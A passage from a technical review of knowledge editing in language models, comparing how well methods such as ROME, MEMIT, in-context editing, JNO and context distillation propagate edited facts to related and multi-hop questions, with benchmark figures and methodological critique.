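The model gave its old answer in at most a third of the failures in any row, so most failed edits changed the answer to the related question without making it correct. On the two larger models, in-context failures were mostly abstentions, while ROME produced more wrong answers. The benchmark scores both as zero, but for most purposes an abstention does less harm than a wrong answer.

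With the fact in the prompt, GPT-3 surprisingly scored lower than the much smaller LLaMA on logical generalization in every subset, for example 31.0% against 57.2% on the popular edits. When the researchers looked at 100 of these questions, they found that GPT-3 had abstained on 49% and LLaMA on 28%. Some of GPT-3's low score may therefore reflect caution about an imaginary situation rather than an inability to draw the inference.

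### Different methods, different questions

Cohen and colleagues counted an edit only if the model gave the new object when asked for the edited fact itself, and a follow-up question only if the model had answered it correctly before the edit. They also checked that the model knew the supporting facts. For instance, they confirmed that it could name a man's children before asking who another person's siblings would be if that man were the person's father.

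The filter makes sense because a model that cannot say which river flows through Rome could fail to name the Tiber even if the edit had propagated. But it removed many edits and questions. On LLaMA, an average of 847 of the 2,000 recent edits remained, with 44% of their questions. For popular edits, 784 of 1,000 remained, with 87% of the questions.

Each method is also scored on its own set of successful edits, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose one method succeeds on only the 20 easiest of 100 edits, and the model then answers half of the follow-up questions correctly. A second method succeeds on all 100, and the model correctly answers half of the questions for the same 20 edits and a quarter for the other 80. The first method scores 50% and the second 30%, although the second did at least as well on every edit.

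Park and Jo (2026) found a real case of this in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blank tokens and fills them in over several steps, instead of writing from left to right. MEMIT often fails on such models when the new answer is several tokens long, because it calculates the edit with the whole answer blank, but the model later has to complete partly filled answers. Park and Jo corrected this by including partly filled answers in the calculation.

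Park and Jo then tested 100 popular edits from RippleEdits. On LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion weights, the correction raised the number of successful edits from 18 to 58, but the score for logical generalization fell from 33% to 14%. On Dream, a similar model, successful edits rose from 20 to 70 and the score fell from 50% to 22%. These drops are misleading as evidence that the correction harms propagation. When Park and Jo compared only edits that succeeded both with and without the correction, the scores were identical, at 33% on LLaDA and 50% on Dream. These comparisons cover just nine edits on LLaDA and eight on Dream, so they can't rule out a modest harm.

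The same problem affects the comparison between ROME and in-context editing. Cohen and colleagues do not give separate counts of successful edits for the two methods on LLaMA and GPT-NeoX, so the overlap between the two sets is unknown. ROME's lead of 1.5 points for recent edits on GPT-NeoX therefore means very little. A difference between the sets is much less likely to explain gaps of 35 to 57 points for popular edits on LLaMA.

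One of Park and Jo's baselines largely avoids the problem, because 99 of its 100 edits succeeded. They applied MEMIT to Qwen2.5, an ordinary left-to-right model with 7 billion weights. The edited model scored 6% on logical generalization and 39% on Compositionality I. Cohen and colleagues had measured 7.0% and 45.9% for MEMIT on GPT-J's popular edits, so MEMIT's edits propagated no better in Qwen2.5, the more recent model.

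### When facts in the prompt do not propagate

Cohen and colleagues tested in-context editing under favourable conditions. The prompt contained one relevant fact, placed directly above the question and introduced with "Imagine that" so that the model would answer as if it were true. A practical system has to find the right fact among many and may need several facts to answer one question.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing* reports that adding new facts to the context can lower accuracy on multi-hop questions by more than 80%. The experiment tested three in-context systems with Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) on 300 questions from MQuAKE, a collection of multi-hop questions about edited facts. Mello and PokeMQA split a question into smaller ones and look up each answer among the edited facts. EditCoT has the model write out its reasoning and then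 revises the steps that conflict with an edit.

To measure accuracy before editing, the researchers gave Mello and PokeMQA the original facts in place of the new ones. The procedure stayed the same, so its complexity alone can't account for the drop. But the control is easier in one respect, because a model that ignores a retrieved sentence placing the Eiffel Tower in Paris can still answer correctly from its weights. If it ignores a sentence placing the tower in Rome, it will get the answer wrong. The drop therefore includes both failures to use the new fact and any confusion the fact causes.

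The paper provides separate evidence of confusion. An edit changes the answers along a chain of reasoning but not the relations the model needs to follow. To find the river that flows past the tower, the model needs the tower's city and then that city's river, whether the tower is in Paris or Rome. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to extract the list of relations from each chain of reasoning, then compared the lists from before and after the edit. A perfect match would score 1, but no system exceeded 0.65. MEMIT, included as an example of weight editing, scored lowest.

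In one example, the question was about the occupation of the chairperson of the Palestine Liberation Organization. The edits replaced Mahmoud Abbas with Regina Ip as chairperson and changed her occupation to basketball player. With PokeMQA, the model found both new facts and reached "basketball player". It then added that the chairperson was actually Mahmoud Abbas, contradicting the edit, and the system ended with a wrong answer.

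The RippleEdits results suggest that a fact given in a prompt can propagate even when it contradicts the weights. On LLaMA, in-context editing averaged 82.8% on the recent edits, which are true and should conflict with the weights much less than the false ones, and 82.5% and 81.3% on the two false subsets. If conflict were the main obstacle, the recent edits should have scored far higher than the false ones. The "Imagine that" wording may have prevented the conflict by presenting the edit as a supposition, which the model did not need to correct. Neither paper compared prompts with and without those words, so this explanation is untested.

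How well a prompt format works also depends on the model. On the full set of 3,000 MQuAKE questions, PokeMQA reached 16.8% with Llama 3.1 but only 2.3% with a Qwen2.5 model of 14 billion weights. On a sample of 300 questions with GPT-4o-mini, it reached 51.3%. Some failures of in-context editing therefore occur because a particular model doesn't follow a long, elaborate procedure.

The paper's own method, DecKER, withholds the new facts while the model plans its answer. For the river question, the model writes a plan with blanks, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in [1]. The river that flows through [1] is [2]." A search checks whether one of the edited facts fits the first blank. If so, DecKER inserts "Rome", and if not, the model fills the blank from its own weights. The same process fills the next blank. Because the plan is the same with or without the edit, the new fact can't divert the reasoning.

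The researchers also tried these methods on two-hop questions from RippleEdits. Each method had to answer the same 500 popular and 1,137 random questions, so this comparison doesn't have the problem of shifting subsets. These are the percentages of correct answers with Llama 3.1:

| Method | Type | Popular | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | weight edit | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| AlphaEdit | weight edit | 8.6 | 9.6 |
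| Mello | in-context | 25.8 | 32.7 |
| PokeMQA | in-context | 30.4 | 33.1 |
| EditCoT | in-context | 31.6 | 22.3 |
| DecKER, with a single plan | in-context | 46.6 | 46.1 |

In-context editing again scores well above weight editing, although another in-context method, DeepEdit, scored only 3.4% and 5.0%. The scores are much lower than the 74% to 85% that Cohen and colleagues measured for LLaMA on Compositionality I. They removed failed edits and questions the model couldn't answer beforehand, and they put the right fact in the prompt, whereas these systems had to search for it. The paper didn't test the simple "Imagine that" prompt on its questions, so it's impossible to say how much each of these causes contributes to the difference.

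### Editors designed for ripple effects

Other methods write the consequences into the weights together with the fact. GLAME takes related facts from a knowledge graph, and ChainEdit derives them with logical rules. In 2026, Huang and colleagues proposed JNO (Joint Neighborhood Optimization), which is also meant to protect facts that should not change.

They began by measuring both kinds of error on GPT-J with five existing editors, including ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and GLAME. On average, 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed took their new values, but 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. GLAME did best on both measures, with 68.2% and 54.5% respectively.

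For each edit, JNO first assembles a neighbourhood of related facts. When the tower moves to Rome, "The Eiffel Tower is in Italy" belongs among the facts to change, and the name of its builder belongs among those to protect. ROME calculates a new value vector for one fact, but JNO calculates one for every fact that should change, and it does so jointly. If $k_i$ is the key for fact $i$, $v_i$ its new value and $o_i^*$ its new object, JNO minimises

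$$\sum_i -\log P(o_i^* \mid v_i) \;+\; \alpha \sum_i (1+d_i)\,\|v_i - Wk_i\|^2 \;+\; \beta \sum_{i<j} s_{ij}\,\|v_i - v_j\|^2$$

The first sum makes the new answers probable. The second keeps each value close to the layer's current output. The number $d_i$ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between key $i$ and any protected key, so JNO allows a smaller change where a protected fact is close by. In the third sum, $s_{ij}$ is roughly one divided by the squared distance between two keys, so this sum pushes two values together when their keys are close.

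The third sum is there because the layer multiplies every key by the same matrix. That matrix can send two similar keys to very different values only if it has large entries, which would disturb many other facts. In the extreme case, two prompts both begin with the tower's name, so their keys at that name are identical. The layer then gives the same output for both, and that output has to produce "Rome" in one prompt and "Italy" in the other.

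Before JNO changes any weights, it checks that the planned values make the new answers probable. If the main fact or more than one of its consequences fails this check, JNO abandons the edit. Otherwise, it changes the weights with an update like AlphaEdit's.

Huang and colleagues tested JNO on 839 popular edits from RippleEdits, applied in succession in batches of ten. They scored every edit, including failures and the ones that JNO refused to make. On Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, the percentages were:

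| Method | Efficacy | Logical generalization | Subject aliasing | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 95.2 | 58.3 | 61.1 | 43.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.2 | 60.5 | 62.6 | 55.7 |
| JNO | 96.2 | 72.1 | 73.3 | 72.4 |

Removing the third sum from the objective lowered logical generalization from 72.1% to 61.2%, and removing the second lowered relation specificity from 72.4% to 56.1%, so both sums seem to work as the researchers intended. JNO refused 3.7% of the edits. Without the refusals, efficacy rose to 98.9%, but logical generalization dropped to 66.4%, perhaps because the edits that JNO would have refused damaged others in the series.

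To keep the comparison fair, Huang and colleagues gave every method the related facts as additional edits, so these scores do not measure propagation from a single fact. If one of those edits places the tower in Italy, a correct answer about its country shows only that the method stored that edit. The additional edits probably had a large effect on the scores. MEMIT scored 56.5% on logical generalization with GPT-J in this experiment, compared with 7.0% when Cohen and colleagues edited one fact at a time. The other differences between the experiments should mostly have made the new test harder, since it counted failed edits and applied hundreds of edits in a row. Consistent with this, MEMIT's score for subject aliasing fell from 100% to 57.1%.

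JNO shows that a model can store a fact and a list of its consequences together with less damage than before, if someone works out the consequences first. Context distillation might supply the consequences automatically, through the teacher's probabilities. RippleEdits would be a good test of this, but none of these four studies ran a context-distilled model on it, and it is unclear whether anyone else has. Huang and colleagues' main comparison on RippleEdits also leaves out in-context editing. A test of distillation should score every method on the same questions, whether or not the edit succeeded.

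## Why rank-one edits fail on two-hop questions

After ROME edits to popular subjects, LLaMA did much worse on two-hop questions in RippleEdits when the edited fact was the second step than when it was the first. The order probably matters because a model tends to look up the two facts in different layers, while ROME changes only one layer.

### Longer chains of facts

Zhong, Wu and colleagues built *MQuAKE* (2023), a benchmark of questions that take two, three or four facts in sequence to answer. They took chains of facts from Wikidata, changed one or more facts in each chain, and had ChatGPT write three versions of each question. One question is "In which city is the headquarters of the employer of WALL-E's creator located?" The original answer is Emeryville, because Andrew Stanton created WALL-E and his employer, Pixar, has its headquarters there. The edits make James Watt the creator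 of WALL-E and move the University of Glasgow, Watt's employer, to Beijing, so the right answer becomes Beijing. A model passes if it answers any of the three versions correctly.

GPT-J was poor at chaining facts even before any edits. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues tested it only on chains whose separate facts it could recall, and it answered just 40.5% of the multi-hop questions. After ROME edits, it recalled all the separate facts in 84.6% of the chains but answered only 7.4% of the questions. When the edited model wrote out its reasoning first, it answered 19.9%, compared with 39.5% before editing. Written reasoning puts "James Watt" into the text, so the model can process the name from its first layer, like any other word in the prompt.

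Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, tested ROME on a later version of the dataset, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the older ones. These are their percentages for GPT-J:

| Method | Direct questions | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops | All multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 52.5 | 32.9 | 17.6 | 17.1 | 23.2 |
| CaKE | 85.3 | 61.8 | 46.8 | 62.6 | 56.3 |
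| MCircKE | 85.2 | 64.6 | 49.4 | 66.3 | 59.3 |

CaKE trains the model on synthetic multi-hop examples that use the new fact. MCircKE, the researchers' own method, trains only selected parts of the model.

ROME's direct score is low here, so some of its multi-hop failures may come from edits that didn't work, especially since one question can depend on up to four edits. The comparison is cleaner on Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights, where ROME scored 85.8% on direct questions but only 39.0% on multi-hop ones.

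### Two lookups in sequence

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied how unedited models complete prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to get from "Imagine" to John Lennon, whom the prompt never names, and then from Lennon to Yoko Ono. To find where Lennon first appears inside the model, they took the vector at one token and layer and inserted it into a second prompt that leads the model to describe what the vector represents. If the model then wrote about Lennon, they counted the vector as representing him.

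They ran this test on six models, including Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and 32 layers. When that model answered correctly, the intermediate name first appeared at layer 8.9 on average, at the last token of the first step ("Imagine" in the example). Important information began to reach the end of the prompt around layer 10, and the final answer appeared there around layer 13.5. The model therefore seems to finish the first lookup and then use the result as the subject of the second. But they found the intermediate name in only 46% of the correct cases, so the model may sometimes reach the answer in a different way.

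When the model knew both facts separately but still answered the two-hop question wrong, the intermediate name appeared later, at layer 11.9, while information began to move to the end of the prompt earlier, around layer 7.5. Attention may have started copying from "Imagine" before the vector there represented Lennon. Not all models showed this delay. In the 13-billion-weight Llama 2, the intermediate name appeared slightly earlier in failures than in successes.

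Another experiment provides better evidence that the second lookup comes too late. Biran and colleagues copied a vector from a later layer into an earlier one at the same token and let the model continue from there. A vector that already represents Lennon then goes through the early layers again, where the model may store facts about him. This corrected 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token. These percentages are upper limits on what extra layers could achieve, because the researchers tried many pairs of layers and counted a success if any pair worked.

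### When an edit comes too early or too late

Suppose ROME has edited layer 5 so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the prompt is "The city of the building that houses the restaurant Le Jules Verne is". When the vector at "Verne" passes through layer 5, it still represents a restaurant, so its key is unlike the tower's and the edit adds little to it. The vector comes to represent the Eiffel Tower only later, say at layer 9, and it never goes back through layer 5. The tower's city then has to come from the weights of later layers, which still lead to "Paris".

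An edit at layer 15 could come late enough for questions that use the edited fact in the second hop, but it might then fail on questions that use it in the first. To answer "Which country is the Eiffel Tower in?", the model needs to retrieve the edited location, Rome, early enough for the remaining layers to retrieve Italy.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, tested this on GPT-J. They used 240 two-hop questions from MQuAKE in which the edit changed the first fact and 359 in which it changed the second. The prompts led the model to answer immediately, without written reasoning. They also tried a remedy, Redundant Editing, which calculates a separate ROME edit for each of several layers and then combines the edited layers in one model. The middle three columns of the table give the percentage of two-hop questions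 answered correctly. Specificity and fluency were measured on 100 CounterFact edits.

| Layers edited | First fact edited | Second fact edited | Average | Specificity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 16.1 | 76.3 | 620.9 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 6.7 | 14.6 | 69.3 | 617.9 |
| 15 | 14.2 | 8.9 | 11.6 | 65.6 | 602.1 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 65.6 | 543.2 |
| 5, 10, 20 | 27.9 | 12.5 | 20.2 | 50.8 | 461.8 |
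| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 31.6 | 17.0 | 289.8 |

The first four rows are consistent with the model doing two lookups in sequence. Early edits worked best when the new fact was the first step, and late edits when it was the second.

Late edits also often failed when the wording changed, which is the second failure pattern He and colleagues describe. After a second-fact edit at layer 5, the model answered a reworded direct question correctly in 79.7% of cases, compared with only 28.1% after an edit at layer 20. The likely reason is that words before the subject have more influence on its vector in higher layers, so a key calculated from one wording fits another less well. When the researchers compared a subject's key in the original prompt with its key in a reworded prompt, the average cosine similarity fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25. The late edits' 10.0%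 on two-hop questions is therefore more impressive than it looks, because most of those edits didn't even carry over to a rewording.

The third pattern affects edits to the first fact. Asked for the tower's country, an edited model may answer "Rome", because the edit makes that word so probable that it displaces "Italy". To measure this, the researchers blocked the model from giving the intermediate answer and identified the questions it then got right. After edits at layer 5, the model had missed 29.8% of those questions when the intermediate answer was allowed, compared with 3.2% for the unedited model and 55.8% after editing six layers.

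Editing six layers raised the average two-hop score from 16.1% to 31.6%. All of the gain came from questions in which the edit changed the second fact, and the score fell by five points when it changed the first. But specificity also fell, from 76.3% to 17.0%, so the model usually preferred the new answer for unrelated subjects too. Fluency, which measures how varied the generated word sequences are, fell by more than half, so the text became very repetitive.

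This loss of specificity makes the gain hard to interpret. When an edit changes the second fact, its new object is also the correct answer to the two-hop question, so a model that gives this object too readily will score well whether or not it has followed the chain. When an edit changes the first fact, the same tendency produces the wrong answer. The scores moved in these directions. After six-layer edits to the second fact, the model's accuracy on the unedited first step also fell from 74.9% to 50.1%. He and colleagues attribute the gain to better generalization and to more possible routes through the layers, which may be partly right. To separate these explanations, one could ask similar two-hop questions that lead to a different subject and check whether the model still gives the edited answer.

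### Editing a circuit instead of a layer

MCircKE, a method from Zhao and colleagues, traces the connections a model uses to answer a multi-hop question and trains only the components on that route, which they call a circuit. It starts with a question, such as who is head of state of Fernando Santos's country, and a matching question about Lionel Messi. It then estimates how much each connection between attention heads and MLPs contributes to the difference between the two answers. It keeps the few thousand strongest connections and trains small changes to the weights of the components they join, including attention weights, which ROME does not change.

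On 1,000 MQuAKE cases with GPT-2 Large, training only the MLPs scored 58.9% on direct questions but 26.0% on multi-hop ones. Training the circuit scored 73.2% on direct questions and 67.7% on multi-hop ones, while training the whole model scored 61.4% and 39.3%. Attention therefore seems to matter for using a new fact, though training too many components also lowers scores. MCircKE's advantage was smaller on Qwen2.5, where it scored 46.2% on multi-hop questions and ROME scored 39.0%. CaKE had more than doubled ROME's score on GPT-J, but on Qwen2.5 it scored 35.4%, below ROME.

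MCircKE also requires information that a practical editor often lacks. It finds the circuit by joining the facts in a chain into a multi-hop question, so someone must know in advance what kind of inference the model will need. The researchers found that circuits for different questions overlap far more than random sets of components do, which suggests that one circuit might serve many edits, but they haven't tested this.

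Their analysis of attention heads supports a looser version of the two-lookup account. In GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, heads that mainly helped produce the intermediate answer had a median layer of 23, compared with layer 31 for heads that mainly helped produce the final answer. But 31 of the 54 heads with a noticeable effect contributed substantially to both. The researchers also measured the effect on the intermediate answer with a separate one-hop question, so the experiment doesn't directly show that the first lookup happens inside a two-hop question.

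### Whether the old fact survives

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) argue that ROME and MEMIT suppress old facts without replacing them, and that this is why edits fail to propagate. They trained a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that deletes some of the weights in an edited matrix. They trained it to make the old answer more probable than the new one while deleting few weights and keeping the model's other predictions close to the original.

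Holmov and colleagues trained one mask for each combination of model and editing method, because a separate mask for every edit could be fitted to that one fact and would prove little. For ROME, they trained the mask on 3,000 CounterFact edits and tested it on 1,700 others. On GPT-2 XL, deleting 10% of the edited layer's weights reversed 83% of the training edits and 82% of the test edits. The paper's summary gives 80% for training edits and over 70% for test edits. This slightly overstates the result for ROME on Qwen2.5, where the mask reversed 68% of the test edits and had to delete 15.3% of the weights. For relations absent from training, the ROME masks reversed 77% of edits on GPT-2 XL and 59% on Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights.

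These results are strong evidence that the old answers survive. The same mask restores "Paris" for one edit and "soccer" for another, so the answers must come from the remaining weights rather than the mask. Without deleting anything, He and colleagues found that the old answer was still among the ten most probable tokens in 46% of cases after ROME edits. A model may also be able to deduce an old fact again. *ThinkEval* (2025) describes how edited-out information can return through multi-step inference when connected facts stay unchanged. If a model still places the tower beside the Seine, it can infer that the tower is in Paris.

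To try to explain how the new answer gets the highest score, Holmov and colleagues also measured how much each attention and MLP layer raised that score. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer contributed 35 times more than normal, and attention in later layers then contributed much more than usual. The mask removed most of this increase. They call the effect overattention, but their measurement doesn't show that the model attends more to the subject. The model could attend to the subject as much as before, with attention contributing more because it copies a stronger signal from the edited layer.

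In another experiment, they kept the mask in place while ROME calculated its edits, and the success rate dropped from 98% to 38%. They conclude that edits need the weights that the mask deletes, which is too strong, since more than a third of the edits still succeeded. The drop is also hard to interpret because deleting any tenth of a layer's weights might hinder editing. Repeating the test with random masks of the same size would show how much of the drop is due to these particular weights.

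The claim about propagation has weaker support, because the researchers didn't test their edited or masked models on ripple effects or multi-hop questions. In-context editing is a counterexample to the idea that an edit can't propagate while the old fact survives. It leaves every weight unchanged, yet Cohen and colleagues found that LLaMA answered far more two-hop questions correctly with it than with ROME. And if ROME failed simply because the model was still using the old fact, most of the wrong answers should have been the old ones, but most weren't. An old fact in later layers can explain why a model still answers "Paris" when a question refers to the tower through its restaurant, but not why it answers "Rome" when someone asks for a country.

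### When related facts change together

In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the researchers looked for a property of the unedited model that predicts which related facts an edit will change. They used the gradient of each fact, a list with one number per weight that gives how much the probability of the answer would rise if that weight increased slightly. For an edited fact with question $q_x$ and answer $a_x$, and a related fact with question $q_y$ and answer $a_y$, they define

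$$\text{GradSim}(x,y)=\cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x\mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y\mid q_y)\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The idea is easiest to see with ordinary training. A small step $\eta\,\nabla_\theta P(a_x\mid q_x)$ makes $a_x$ more probable, and it changes the probability of $a_y$ by approximately

$$\eta\,\nabla_\theta P(a_x\mid q_x)\cdot\nabla_\theta P(a_y\mid q_y)$$

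A small step along the first answer's gradient also makes the second answer more probable if the two gradients point in similar directions, but hardly changes its probability if they are perpendicular. This reasoning only makes a connection plausible, because ROME doesn't take such a step, and GradSim uses the old answers while the test concerns the new ones.

Qin and colleagues tested GradSim on RippleEdits with ROME and MEMIT, using GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. GradSim correlated with success in updating related facts that should change, with a coefficient of up to 0.85. The data formed two clusters, which the researchers attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits, so some of the correlation may reflect the gap between the clusters. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that similar gradients cause edits to propagate.

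High gradient similarity can also spread an edit to the wrong place. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria" as well. The gradients of the statement and its negation were very similar. The paper's abstract associates its failure cases with low similarity, but its negation results show the reverse. The abstract's description does fit the tests across languages, where similarity was mostly close to zero and a fact edited in English or Chinese rarely carried over to the other language.

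ROME's formula helps to explain the negation failure. For one weight matrix and one token, the gradient is a column vector times the key, $\delta k^T$, where $\delta$ measures how the answer's probability depends on the layer's output. The cosine similarity of two such gradients is therefore

$$\cos(\delta_x,\delta_y)\,\cos(k_x,k_y)$$

The word "not" comes after DiCaprio's name, so the key at the name is the same for the statement and its negation, and the second factor is 1. Only the layers after the edit can take the "not" into account. A two-hop question that refers to DiCaprio through one of his films doesn't contain his name, so it may have no token that produces a similar key at the edited layer.

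Later studies support parts of this explanation. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports that nine leading editing methods all failed completely on four datasets when the questions contained a simple negation, so the problem isn't limited to ROME and MEMIT. The explanation also fits He and colleagues' finding that edits generalize less well in layers where rewordings produce less similar keys, since key similarity is one factor in gradient similarity.

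The evidence is less consistent for facts that should stay the same. Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between GradSim and what happened to these facts, whereas Huang and colleagues found that these facts changed more often when their keys were close to the edited key. The two studies measured similarity and damage differently, so their results don't directly contradict each other. GradSim was a good predictor only for facts that should change, but an editor also needs to know which other facts are at risk.

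## Distilling the definition of a new entity

Context distillation might teach a model a fact's consequences as well as the fact itself. Padmanabhan and colleagues tested this on new entities, meaning people, products, events and other things that appeared after most of their models' training text was written. The new information about each entity was a single defining sentence.

### From a general prompt to a definition

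The original experiment, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used one fixed prompt of about 4,600 words, made up of fourteen conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. Askell and colleagues put this prompt in front of many text samples, half of them general training text and half questions from the website Stack Exchange, and ran a model with 52 billion weights on them. For every token, they stored the 50 highest probabilities and the sum of the rest. They then trained models of several sizes to reproduce these probabilities without the prompt. The distilled models did about as well as prompted ones on many tests, although human judges preferred the prompted model's answers about 53% of the time.

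Only the largest of these students had a copy of itself as its teacher. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) treats using the same model as teacher and student as part of the definition of context distillation.

A prompt about how to behave affects the model's predictions on a wide range of text, so general text can serve as the transfer set. But the definition of a new pop group affects the model's predictions on very little text. On an ordinary web page, a teacher with that definition and a student without it would give almost the same probabilities, so the student would learn almost nothing. Padmanabhan and colleagues therefore made a separate transfer set for each entity.

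### The algorithm

The procedure starts with a definition such as "NewJeans is a South Korean girl group formed by ADOR." A generator model receives this sentence and writes five continuations. The researchers tried both the model that is about to learn the fact and a stronger one, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, as the generator. If a continuation doesn't mention NewJeans, they add the name at the front.

The teacher then processes the definition followed by a continuation, while the student processes the continuation alone, and training minimises the average divergence between their predictions:

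$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|c|-\ell}\sum_{j=\ell+1}^{|c|} D_{KL}\big(P_t[\,\cdot \mid d,\, c_{<j}] \;\|\; P_s[\,\cdot \mid c_{<j}]\big)$$

Here $d$ is the definition, $c$ is a continuation of $|c|$ tokens, $c_{<j}$ is the part of $c$ before token $j$, and $\ell$ is the position where the entity's name ends. $P_t$ and $P_s$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities.

The sum leaves out all tokens up to the end of the name, because until the name appears, the student's input doesn't show that the sentence is about NewJeans. Training the student on those tokens would make it more likely to predict Korean pop groups after many unrelated openings.

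### One token

Suppose the entity is the 2020 television serial *Dracula*, which the definition describes as a horror drama for television. Suppose also that a continuation begins "Dracula is a gripping" and the next word can only be one of three. Without the definition, the model predicts a word that fits the famous novel.

| Next word | Teacher $p$ | Student $q$ | $p \ln(p/q)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
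| series | 0.80 | 0.05 | 2.22 |
| novel | 0.10 | 0.85 | −0.21 |
| story | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The loss on this token is the sum of the last column, about 2.0 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). A language model gives each word a score and converts the scores to probabilities. The derivative of the loss with respect to a word's score is $q - p$, which is −0.75 for "series", 0.75 for "novel" and 0 for "story". A training step therefore raises the score of "series" and lowers the score of "novel" by the same amount.

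If the teacher and student agree on a token, $p$ equals $q$ for every word, so the loss and its derivatives are zero. In a continuation with 30 tokens after the name, "series" might be the only one on which they differ. The average loss would then be 0.07 nats, but all the learning would come from that token.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the same continuation also trains the model to predict words that the definition doesn't affect. Its loss on each word is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gives that word. If a word has a probability of 0.1 with or without the definition, its loss is 2.3 nats under fine-tuning and zero under distillation.

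Padmanabhan and colleagues looked for this pattern in real continuations by measuring how much the definition helped GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights, predict each token. The definition raised the probability of words copied from it the most. It also raised the probability of some words it only implies, such as "Dhaka" when the definition describes a bridge in Bangladesh. The probability of "asset", in a context the definition didn't cover, hardly changed. This method measures only the probability of the word that was written, not the full divergence, but it indicates which tokens contribute most to the training.

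The same property offers some protection from errors in the transfer set. One of GPT-Neo's own continuations gives NewJeans an invented debut date of November 2007. Fine-tuning on that sentence would train the model to predict "2007". In distillation, the student instead copies the teacher's probabilities for every possible year, and nothing in the definition favours 2007.

In practice, the researchers divided both models' scores by 2 before converting them to probabilities, which flattens the distributions and gives unlikely words more influence on the training. In the example, this would lower the teacher's probability for "series" from 0.80 to 0.59, raise the student's from 0.05 to 0.15, and reduce the loss to about 0.55 nats.

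The loss depends on every change that the definition makes to the teacher's predictions, including changes unrelated to the entity. A Wikipedia sentence at the top of the prompt may make encyclopedic language more probable, and the student will learn that too. Better predictions on Wikipedia sentences therefore do not by themselves prove that the student has learned about the entity.

### Two tests of inference

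Both benchmarks in these experiments come from earlier work by an overlapping group. Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2023) wrote the first, Entity Inferences, by hand for *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?* It has 170 incomplete sentences about 85 television shows, natural disasters and invented people, and each sentence has about ten possible endings. Some correct endings are in the definition, such as a show's genre, while others require common sense. For example, "Dracula makes me" should end with "scared" rather than "athletic". The model passes if it gives the correct ending the highest probability. To measure specificity, the researchers test the model on similar sentences about other entities.

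The second benchmark, Entity Cloze by Date (ECBD), is much harder. The model has to predict a phrase missing from a real Wikipedia sentence about the entity. For example, one sentence about PitchCom, a wireless system that baseball players use to request pitches, describes an extension tube that puts something closer to the player's ear, and the missing word is "sound". The definition is the first sentence of the entity's Wikipedia article. Padmanabhan and colleagues used a version with 1,000 sentences about 153 entities from 2022. Only 29 of the missing phrases appear in the definition, compared with 92 of 170 in Entity Inferences.

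The score on ECBD is perplexity, and lower is better. A perplexity of 31 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing each token from 31 equally likely options. Perplexities are not comparable between models because models divide text into tokens differently. The specificity test measures the change in perplexity on 40 sentences about well-known entities.

Onoe and colleagues had already found that existing ways of changing weights did poorly on ECBD entities from 2020 and 2021. GPT-Neo's perplexity was 38.8 before any update and 22.5 with the definition in the prompt, but fine-tuning on the definition lowered it only to 36.8, and MEND raised it to 48.6. Training for longer made the results worse. On the 152 sentences whose answer appeared word for word in the definition, the two methods lowered perplexity from 21.1 to 12.1 and 12.6, because they had mostly taught the model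 to repeat the definition.

Answers that appear verbatim in the edit can inflate scores on other tests of propagation too. *PropMEND* (2025), which trains a successor to MEND specifically for propagation, reports such answers for 31.9% of the propagation questions in its RippleEdits test set.

### Entity Inferences: close to the definition in the prompt

These percentages are for GPT-2 XL. The ROME result comes from Onoe and colleagues, and the others come from both papers or from Padmanabhan and colleagues alone.

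| Method | Accuracy | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| No new information | 32.9 | 32.9 |
| ROME | 54.3 | 29.9 |
| Fine-tuning on the definition | 62.9 | 24.1 |
| Fine-tuning on the definition and transfer set | 59.4 | 33.8 |
| Distillation, transfer set by GPT-2 XL | 58.2 | 31.4 |
| Distillation, transfer set by GPT-3.5 | 65.3 | 28.7 |
| Definition in the prompt | 64.1 | 32.9 |

With GPT-3.5's sentences, the distilled student answered 65.3% of the 170 questions correctly, compared with 64.1% for the same model with the definition in its prompt. This is a difference of only two answers (111 and 109), so the two did equally well for practical purposes. Fine-tuning on the definition produced 107 correct answers. Its main disadvantage was that it lowered accuracy on other entities by 8.8 points, twice as much as distillation did.

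ROME also raised accuracy a good deal here, though by less than either. (Onoe and colleagues report its gain as 23.5 points, but their own figures give 21.4.) MEND did worse, raising accuracy on GPT-Neo from 34.1% to 41.8%, compared with 65.9% for distillation with sentences written by GPT-3.5.

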